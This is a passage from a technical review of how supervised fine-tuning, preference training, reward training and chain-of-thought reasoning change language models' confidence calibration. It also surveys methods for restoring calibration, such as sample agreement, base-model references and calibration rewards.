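According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both did much worse than SFT, but they had slightly lower calibration error than the starting checkpoint, and only DPO had a lower AUROC than that checkpoint.

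Xie and colleagues attribute the lower errors to higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. This explains most of the change after GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the error fell by 2.8. It explains less of the change after DPO, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and the error fell by 4.6.

On TriviaQA without supporting documents, accuracy barely changed, but the error fell from 0.255 to 0.191 after GRPO and to 0.172 after DPO. Here the models had changed the point at which they switch from "No" to "Yes". Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. In the starting model, the fifth group had an average confidence of 1.00 and an accuracy of 45%. After GRPO, the fifth group had an average confidence of 0.01 and an accuracy of 44%, while the sixth had a confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 67%. The switch now came at an accuracy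 of about 50%, which is the right place for a model that can only answer yes or no. Confidence was still almost always close to 0 or 1.

SFT restored those intermediate values. On the same questions, confidence after SFT was 0.46 for the group with 44% accuracy and 0.64 for the group with 64% accuracy. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning. They train the model on its own correct answers, which they call self-distillation. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions reduced it to 83.1%.

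The repaired confidence can help decide when a model should look up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model do so on TriviaQA only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's share of questions with lookups only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidences lie between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. By looking up documents for 58% of the questions, the SFT model got 95% of the accuracy gain it would get from looking them up for all questions.

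The success of SFT here depends on its training examples, which included correct and incorrect answers labelled "Yes" and "No". SFT therefore applied log loss directly to the probability that Xie and colleagues later measured, on questions of the same kind as those in the test. GRPO and DPO also trained on self-assessments, so the comparison between the losses is reasonably fair. The results do not show whether ordinary SFT on conversations would have repaired the model, or what happened to cluster mass, which the researchers did not measure.

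The DPO run was also unusual because the rejected response for math and trivia questions was always an empty string. Those pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer to an empty one. Pairs of real responses could affect confidence differently.

### Qwen3-8B during reward training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on math problems, with extended reasoning turned off and a reward for correct answers. During training, the model's average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The starting model had already gone through post-training, although the paper's tables label it "Base", so the run shows further sharpening of a tuned model.

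Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A 1,000-token solution could reach 0.88 on that measure only if its tokens had a typical probability of about 0.9999, so the published values may instead be some kind of average over tokens. Either way, they reflect the probability the model assigns to its wording, and they could rise without any change in how often it gives each final answer.

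Calibration did not get worse on every measure. These are averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Model and measure | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, token-based | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| After GRPO, token-based | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Start, verbalized | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| After GRPO, verbalized | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

Ma and colleagues introduce positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, because ECE can fall simply when accuracy rises. After GRPO, positive calibration error increased for token-based confidence but fell for verbalized confidence. They cite the increase as evidence that GRPO aggravates overconfidence.

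The positive error reported after GRPO is larger than the total ECE, which would be impossible if it were a part of that total, as the published formula defines it. The reported value must instead be an average within the overconfident bins. An increase then means that the gap between confidence and accuracy is wider in those bins, but the model could be overconfident on fewer answers than before.

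A more serious inconsistency is between the training curve and the table, which must use different questions or different definitions of confidence. The ECE is always at least as large as average confidence minus average accuracy. After GRPO, accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, was 42.5%. If average confidence on those problems had been 0.98, the ECE would have to be at least 0.55, but the reported value is 0.370. The rise in confidence during training is good evidence of sharpening, but the exact amount of overconfidence it caused is uncertain.

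Ma and colleagues propose a training method, DCPO, that keeps the correctness reward unchanged and separately trains the model to state its confidence. The model writes a solution, then a number for its confidence. The correctness reward affects only the solution tokens, and a second reward affects only the confidence tokens. The second reward is highest when the stated confidence matches a target that mixes the correctness of that solution with the share of correct solutions in its group. With DCPO, accuracy averaged 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell to 0.128. A method that combined correctness and calibration in a single reward reached a similar ECE of 0.139, but its accuracy was only 56.5%.

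DCPO's confidence reward does not guarantee calibration, because it penalizes the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the target. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time and cannot distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 after a right solution and 0.35 after a wrong one. The average absolute difference is smallest when the stated confidence is always 0.85, whereas the average squared difference would be smallest at 0.70, the correct value. The method worked fairly well in practice, but it calibrates only the stated confidence, and the distribution of the model's answers still comes from correctness training.

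### Conflicting results on supervised fine-tuning

Results from the Mistral lineage suggest that SFT does little harm to calibration, and it clearly improved calibration in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. In other studies, it damaged calibration considerably.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model LLaMA-7B on two instruction datasets. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant contains conversations that volunteers wrote. They measured calibration with the same single-token tasks that they used for Pythia. With equal amounts of data from each dataset, three passes of ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and OpenAssistant harmed it less. They suspect that the variety of the examples explains the difference, since Alpaca's responses are much more alike than OpenAssistant's.

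Calibration usually got worse with each additional pass over the data. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA-7B after the first pass, but its calibration then worsened. Training with LoRA instead of updating the whole model often kept the increase in calibration error to around 0.001 per pass. These results fit the earlier explanation that memorizing a small dataset makes a model overconfident, so they do not contradict the argument for log loss.

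In the same experiment, Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to the model they had already fine-tuned on Alpaca, and surprisingly, calibration did not get significantly worse. However, the fine-tuning had already caused much of the miscalibration, and they ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which had protected calibration in the earlier stage. The result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF is harmless to a calibrated model.

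Huang, Lu and Zeng's 2025 study of label smoothing also found a marked loss of calibration after instruction tuning in each of the open models it examined. Label smoothing changes the target of SFT. The token in the example might get 90% of the probability instead of all of it, with the other 10% spread over the whole vocabulary. This counteracts overconfidence, but the loss is then no longer lowest at the true probabilities. With these numbers, it is lowest when a token that occurs 70% of the time gets about 63%. The method helps when this distortion offsets the overconfidence from fine-tuning.

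*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a related problem when training data are not representative of the task. SFT on data in widely used languages left the models miscalibrated and improved accuracy little or not at all. Label smoothing again reduced the miscalibration, without any training data in less common languages.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several confidence scores on question sets that included many ambiguous questions. An answer's frequency among the model's samples was a more reliable measure of confidence than its likelihood or the model's own assessment of it. This was true with and without instruction tuning, and using the sampling-based score reduced the miscalibration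 that tuning had caused. That score is close to cluster mass, although it counts only exact repetitions and so misses paraphrases. SFT may therefore distort token probabilities more than answer frequencies, which would help explain why the Mistral SFT model did comparatively well on the semantic measure. No study has yet tested this by applying both kinds of measure to the same SFT runs.

### Which comparisons isolate the training method

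The studies differ in where they start, what they change and how they measure confidence:

| Study | Starting model | What changes | Confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues, most pairs | pretrained | whole recipe and prompt format | cluster mass |
| Nakkiran and colleagues, Mistral lineage | pretrained | SFT, then DPO | cluster mass |
| Kadavath and colleagues | pretrained | RLHF | option letter |
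| GPT-4 report | pretrained | whole recipe | option letter |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | pretrained | whole recipe; chat template separately | option letter, self-assessment |
| Zhu and colleagues | pretrained | SFT data and method, then RLHF | single tokens |
| Xie and colleagues | already tuned | SFT, GRPO or DPO | label probability, self-assessment |
| Ma and colleagues | already tuned | GRPO or a calibration method | token probabilities, stated confidence |

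Xie and colleagues compare training methods most cleanly, because all three runs use the same starting checkpoint, tasks and number of steps. Ma and colleagues isolate the effect of additional GRPO on one model. Zhu and colleagues isolate the effects of the choice of SFT data and of using full fine-tuning or LoRA. The comparison within the Mistral lineage is the only one that starts from a pretrained model, separates SFT from a later stage and measures cluster mass, but it doesn't hold the data fixed.

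None of these experiments measures cluster mass in copies of one pretrained model trained separately with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same questions. The evidence that post-training as a whole often harms calibration is strong because it covers several model families and measures. There is still little evidence about how much each method harms meaning-level calibration, particularly for reinforcement learning.

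## What happens when a model reasons before answering

Chain of thought usually makes a model more accurate, but it also removes the main reason to expect calibration. Next-token training can correct the probability of a meaning only if the model can predict its own answers in advance, and on a problem with several steps it usually can't. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that chain of thought is powerful for the same reason, since the written steps let the model work out an answer it couldn't give immediately.

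Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. About 60% of its solutions reach the right answer (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the rest go wrong at different steps and end in different numbers. To raise the share of its most common answer, the model would have to make the wrong steps less likely. It would need to detect, while choosing a step, that the step leads away from that answer, and a model that could do this would rarely make the mistake.

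If the most common answer is right on 98% of such questions, raising its probability from 0.60 to 0.98 would still lower the expected log loss by 0.42 nats per question, about 18 times the reduction from correcting 70% confidence to 60% in the earlier example. If base models don't make this correction despite the large gain, it is probably hard to learn, as the theory implies. But the theory predicts only that calibration can fail, not whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

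### Underconfidence on problems the model can solve

When Nakkiran and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts on their two mathematics datasets, the base models were underconfident on both. Base models are well calibrated on the same datasets when they answer immediately, so the mathematics itself cannot be the cause of the underconfidence.

The underconfidence comes from comparing the top answer's share of the samples with how often that answer is right. Suppose 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 20 are split evenly among ten wrong answers. The semantic confidence is the top answer's share, 0.6. If the model drew another 50 samples, the right answer would almost certainly lead again. Even if every wrong solution ended in the same number, the right answer would still lead in about 90% of such draws. Across many questions like this one, the top answer is right nearly every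 time but its share is only 0.6, so the calibration error is about 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K as a weak plurality that is almost always correct. The model is underconfident only about the answer that wins the vote, because a single solution is right just 60% of the time.

Instruction-tuned models that reason were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Problem difficulty may explain much of the difference. If the top answer is right on 98% of questions, any large calibration error has to be underconfidence. Harder problems leave room for overconfidence, and the sharpening from reward training pushes models towards it. Faulty reference answers could also contribute, because OpenMathInstruct-2's problems are synthetic and a faulty reference makes a correct, confident answer look wrong.

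### Wrong answers that repeat

If the top answer has a mass of 0.6 on every question in a set, the model is overconfident when that answer is wrong on more than 40% of the questions. Scattered mistakes seldom make a wrong answer the top answer, but a mistake that repeats across samples can.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted these self-consistent errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

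Semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. However, fifteen matching samples don't imply that the model gives an answer a probability of 1. An answer with a probability of 0.95 produces fifteen matching samples 46% of the time, and a temperature of 0.5 makes repeats more likely than they are in the model's own distribution. The study shows that repeated errors are common, but it didn't use reasoning models, so it doesn't show that reasoning causes them. Tan and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

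Models can often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 samples from 53 participants, who drew 50 per case on competition mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of the GPQA results, more than 80% of the samples agreed, but 48% of those agreed answers were wrong, an overconfidence of at least 28 percentage points.

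According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), these two percentages are for GPT-4.1, and the participants, a graduate class, did not log the exact model versions. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

It is less clear how often different models share these errors. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found that models from different companies shared confident errors more often than chance would predict. Both findings can be true, since 9.6% may well be above chance.

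Repeated errors also affect self-consistency, the common technique of sampling several solutions and returning the most frequent answer. Voting almost always returns the model's most likely answer, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect on each of 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 66% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the chance of a correct answer rose by as much as 70 percentage points on a few problems.

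### Switching reasoning on and off in the same weights

Reasoning models also differ from other models in their data and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoids this problem by using Qwen3, which can run in a thinking or non-thinking mode with the same weights. A setting in the chat template selects the mode.

Althoubi tested both modes of Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters, along with four other models, on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Drawing eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6 from each configuration produced 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

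To measure how often errors repeat, Althoubi defines a collision index for each problem. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over all wrong answers a.

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. For example, if five samples are wrong and three of them give 12 while two give 15, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4. It is 0 if all the wrong answers differ and 1 if they are all the same. The table shows the average index and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, first without and then with reasoning.

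| Benchmark | Collisions, 8B | Collisions, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.114 → 0.034 | 0.118 → 0.030 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.798 → 0.170 | 0.787 → 0.139 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 0.305 → 0.060 | 0.314 → 0.048 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.470 → 0.339 | 0.388 → 0.273 |
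| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.214 → 0.150 | 0.186 → 0.114 |

The collision rate rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights. If they were independent and the mode made no difference, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be about 0.001. Individually, six of the ten increases have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

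The increase could have been an artifact of accuracy, because a model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the problems it still gets wrong might be ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. One comparison had too few such problems, and the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12. The intervals are wide here too. Four exclude zero according to the paper's text, but only three do in its table.

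Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on the open-ended benchmarks to between 43% and 65% of the earlier count. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors remain just as scattered.

With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same AIME question still agree only about 20% to 25% of the time. On GPQA Diamond they agree about 75% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Voting can therefore discard many errors on open-ended mathematics, but far fewer on multiple-choice science.

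The last two columns of the table show the opposite effect on voting. When most samples are right, the most common answer is right however the errors are distributed, so repeated errors matter only on the remaining problems. Reasoning reduced the share of those problems from 37% to 14% on average, a factor of 2.7. Its two effects on voting roughly cancel out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples eliminated about 25% of single-sample errors for both the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning ones.

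The same two effects pull calibration in opposite directions, since the top answer is wrong less often but has more probability mass when it is wrong. With reasoning, agreement among the 8-billion-parameter model's samples was slightly worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 without reasoning to 0.92 with it on MATH-500, and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks combined.

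In non-thinking mode, Qwen3 still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 in thinking mode. The experiment mostly compares long reasoning with ordinary worked solutions, so it doesn't contradict the finding that base models spread their answers widely when they switch from immediate answers to a chain of thought.

### One line of reasoning and many

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared immediate answers with answers given after a chain-of-thought prompt, using four datasets and four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One of its confidence measures was answer consistency, the share of ten samples that agree with the most common answer. Reasoning lowered the calibration error of this measure in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, from an average of 0.34 to 0.24. Another measure was the probability of the final answer's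 tokens. Reasoning raised its calibration error in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the average error rose from 0.25 to 0.32.

Cluster mass and answer-token probability come apart because a model that reasons chooses its answer in two stages. If r is a reasoning text, the mass of answer k is

π(k | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(k | x, r), summed over all reasoning texts r.

The answer-token probability is p(k | x, r) for the one reasoning text r that the model wrote. By the end of that text the conclusion is usually obvious, so this probability can be 0.99 in every sample even if only 60% of the texts lead to the most common answer. Measuring how much the texts disagree requires sampling many complete solutions.

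Welch and colleagues tested this explanation by masking every mention of the final answer in a model's reasoning and recomputing the probability of that answer. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On a set of open-ended questions, masking the answer raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

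Higher accuracy cannot fully explain why answer consistency became better calibrated. On the open-ended questions, reasoning made all four models' majority answers less accurate, yet the calibration error still fell. Each model's sampled answers must have agreed less often, which reduced its overconfidence. But the average error of 0.24 is still large, and the sampling settings altered the models' own distributions, in some cases by penalizing tokens that had already appeared.

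*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines how training affects confidence within a single line of reasoning. It covers three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, each trained on the same mathematics problems. The SFT version learned from correct solutions by a larger teacher model, and the reinforcement learning version used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on them.

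Li and colleagues use the word "calibration", but they measure how peaked the next-token distribution is and whether this peakedness ranks successes above failures. Their score, the average negative log probability of the k most likely tokens, is not a probability of being right and does not directly measure cluster mass.

Before any reasoning, the distilled model's score was best at predicting which problems a majority vote would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. The average was 0.53 for the SFT model and 0.32 for the reinforcement learning model. The paper concludes that the reinforcement learning model is poor at judging difficulty, but an AUROC of 0.32 means that its ranking is mostly backwards. Reversing the score would give 0.68, better than the distilled model. The score therefore seems to contain information about difficulty, although a user would need to know to reverse it.

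The order was different after the reasoning. Voting only among the 10% of solutions with the highest scores raised the reinforcement learning model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the SFT model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. In the later part of the text, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its correct ones. These averages give equal weight to four benchmarks, two of which are small sets of competition problems, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

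### Answer frequency and stated confidence in reasoning models

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked four models each question 100 times at temperature 1. They compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. The two were roughly equal for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which was better calibrated than o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was consistently too high.

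The result shows that a reasoning model can have well-calibrated answer frequencies, but not that reasoning was responsible, because o1-preview differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI's selection of questions for the benchmark may also have favoured o1-preview. A question was kept only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong, which lowers the accuracy of GPT-4o and similar models at any given answer frequency. Wei and colleagues also grouped answers by matching strings, so different wordings of one answer could lower its frequency and hide some overconfidence. Still, the finding is compatible with the theory. If the model either remembers a fact or doesn't, a chain of thought does not change much, so the model may be able to predict its answers in advance.

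More reasoning does not reliably improve the calibration of models' stated confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini for answers and percentage confidence at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by more. On StrategyQA, whose questions require implicit reasoning steps, neither changed much.

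Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. As the models reasoned longer, their confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The study didn't measure how often the models repeated an answer, so its results don't show whether cluster mass also rose.

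### Which way the error goes

How reasoning affects calibration depends partly on how well calibrated the model is without it. A base model that answers immediately has little calibration error, and on mathematics a chain of thought makes it underconfident. A tuned model is often overconfident when it answers immediately, so reasoning can improve the calibration of its answer frequencies by making its most frequent answer correct more often or by making its sampled answers agree less.

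The other main factor is the kind of mistake that remains. If the model can solve a problem but occasionally slips, its wrong answers vary, so the most common answer is right but gets too little probability. A misunderstanding repeated in most solutions makes a wrong answer the most common one. The Qwen3 experiment suggests that longer reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often. Overconfidence is therefore most likely on hard problems where the extra reasoning doesn't correct the misunderstanding, especially after reward training.

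A model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and these errors can cancel out in a calibration score for the whole set.

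## What uncertainty survives post-training and how calibration can be restored

A tuned model that gives the same answer in every sample may still contain information about which of its answers are doubtful. In the earlier calculation for preference training, the confidences were too high at β = 1, but taking the square root of the odds would restore the original values. At β = 0.1, starting confidences of 0.70 and 0.90 both rose above 0.999. They remain in the same order, but 50 samples will almost always be unanimous in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the exact probabilities.

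The method that restores calibration can indicate what post-training changed. If a simple rescaling calibrates the tuned model's confidences, post-training mostly changed their scale. If rescaling fails but the model's internal activations yield calibrated confidences, the model still contains the information about its uncertainty, but its outputs no longer show it. If only the original base model yields calibrated confidences, the tuned model may have lost that information.

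To pass this test, the repaired confidences must have a low calibration error and rank right answers above wrong ones, or do well on a measure that rewards both, such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. Ranking matters because giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would also produce a low calibration error.

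### Agreement among samples

The simplest way to estimate a tuned model's confidence in an answer is to measure how often the model repeats it. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and question answering. They sampled one answer to each question, then 100 more, and used the share of those 100 that agreed with the first answer as the model's confidence in it.

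| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |

Agreement was better on both measures, so these models' answer frequencies still contain a good deal of information about uncertainty. The calibration error was only 0.037 on mathematics, but 0.144 on question answering.

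Answer frequencies can also stay fairly well calibrated after preference training. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured cluster frequencies on TriviaQA for three models trained with DPO and found calibration errors of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.07. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the same models had errors of 0.18, 0.11 and 0.34. The two tests use different questions, and without figures for the base models, we can't tell how much the training worsened calibration. Still, a model can have a large error on option letters without having an equally large one on sampled answers.

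Drawing 100 samples for every question takes a lot of compute. Zollo and colleagues instead draw two answers to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions and pool the results. If 100 questions have a token-based confidence near 0.9, and the second answer agrees with the first on 70 of them, the method maps 0.9 to 0.7. New questions then need only one answer. This reduced the error of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, less than that of the 100-sample measure. AUROC stayed at about 0.65, so the method corrected the scale but did not get better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Because it calibrates confidence to agreement rather than correctness, a wrong answer that the model always repeats can keep a high confidence.

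### The base model as a reference

*BaseCal* uses a base model to correct the confidence of its tuned version in two ways. In the first, the base model reads the question and the tuned model's answer, and the average probability it gives the answer's tokens is used as the confidence. The second runs only the tuned model. A linear map converts its final-layer activations into an estimate of the base model's activations, and the base model's output layer turns these into token probabilities. Training the map requires both models and a set of questions, but not their correct answers.

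These are the calibration errors averaged over tuned Llama, Qwen and Olmo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Tuned model's own probabilities | Linear map | Base model re-scores | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
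| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The linear map is the more informative result for our question because it uses the tuned model's own activations. It does nearly as well as the base model, which supports the paper's conclusion that post-training does not entirely remove calibration information. It also worked after each stage of Olmo's post-training. On TriviaQA, the error fell from 0.16 to 0.06 after SFT, from 0.20 to 0.03 after DPO and from 0.21 to 0.03 after RLVR.

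However, even the base model's scores are far from calibrated on three of the five datasets. One likely reason is that these scores are average token probabilities, not cluster masses. Like the length-corrected scores described earlier, they can be too high even when the cluster masses are well calibrated.

A single temperature fitted with labels did better on those three datasets, and much of the damage is therefore a matter of scale. But the right temperature varies between domains. Jin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions reduced a Llama model's calibration error on them from 0.178 to 0.022, while one fitted on general instructions increased it to 0.251. In *BaseCal*, transferring a fitted temperature to another dataset raised the error by 0.09 on average, while transferring the linear map made almost no difference.

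*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the temperature without labels. Simply picking the temperature that brings the tuned model's option probabilities closest to the base model's makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes prefer different options. Suppose the tuned model gives option A 90% and the base model gives it 40%, with B as the only alternative. Raising the temperature can bring A down towards 50% but never below, so the best match is an infinite temperature. The base model's 40% is also a poor estimate of the tuned model's accuracy, since post-training usually improves accuracy.

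Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. On MMLU, it reduced a tuned Gemma model's calibration error from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.097 achieved by fitting the temperature on the small labelled sets available. The reference model does not have to be the one the tuned model was trained from. With a Gemma base model as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's error on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. These results, like the 2022 result in which a temperature of 2.5 corrected an RLHF model's calibration, suggest that option probabilities remain informative after post-training. *DiCal* (2026) also corrects for changes in the process leading to the answer, and reports an error of 0.029 for a Llama model on MMLU, compared with 0.078 for DACA.

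There is a limit to what a reference can reveal without labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a calibrated reference always predicts 50%, while a second model predicts 10% on half of the cases and 70% on the other half. The second model's predictions average 40% rather than 50%, so it cannot also be calibrated. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction raises its predictions to 20% and 80%, which lowers the expected squared error by 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two halves are.

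But if the second model had predicted 30% for one half and 70% for the other, its average would have matched the reference. The true rate could still be 50% in both halves, in which case the second model would be badly miscalibrated, and comparing the two models' predictions would not reveal it. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible only when no set of outcomes could make both models calibrated. Their method, with base models as references, cut calibration error by over 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks for three families of 8-billion-parameter models.

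All of this requires a reference that is reasonably calibrated on the answers in question. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for their reasoning models.

### Rewarding a calibrated statement

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) trains the model to write an answer y followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. Puri and colleagues give its reward as

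R = 1{y is correct} − (q − 1{y is correct})².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by stating the true probability. Because p² rises with p, the model should also give its most likely answer.

Not every proper scoring rule has the second property. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares the squared error with a log score on a toy prediction task. The model trained with the log score soon gave an invalid answer to nearly every question, with a stated confidence of 0, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but never correct. This happened because a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0, while an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is negative for any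 p between 0 and about 0.65. The model trained with the squared error reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02.

RLCR moves uncertainty into the model's stated confidence, but it does not make the sampled answers calibrated. In the 70/30 example, the likelier answer earns 0.49 on average and the other earns 0.09, so training pushes the model to give the likelier answer every time and state a confidence of 0.7. That stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the cluster mass is close to 1, which is overconfident by about 30 points. Puri and colleagues' results on a medical diagnosis task fit this. When they drew three answers per patient, the diversity score was 0.50 after RLCR and 0.62 after training with an ordinary correctness reward.

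One proposal is to train the model to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The model earns a reward for every correct answer, minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one example, it lists tuberculosis at 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. On the diagnosis task, this training raised the average number of correct diagnoses per set of three from 0.65 to 0.77. However, the first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for single-answer RLCR.

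A reasoning model can also state its confidence at two different points. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask for one number before the reasoning and another after the answer. The target for the first is the share of correct responses in the group sampled for that question, since the model has not yet produced a solution to judge. The target for the second is whether this particular answer is correct. With c for correctness (1 or 0) and s for the group's success rate, the reward is

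R = c + [1 − (q_before − s)²] + [1 − (q_after − c)²],

plus a point for following the format. On a set of math problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence.

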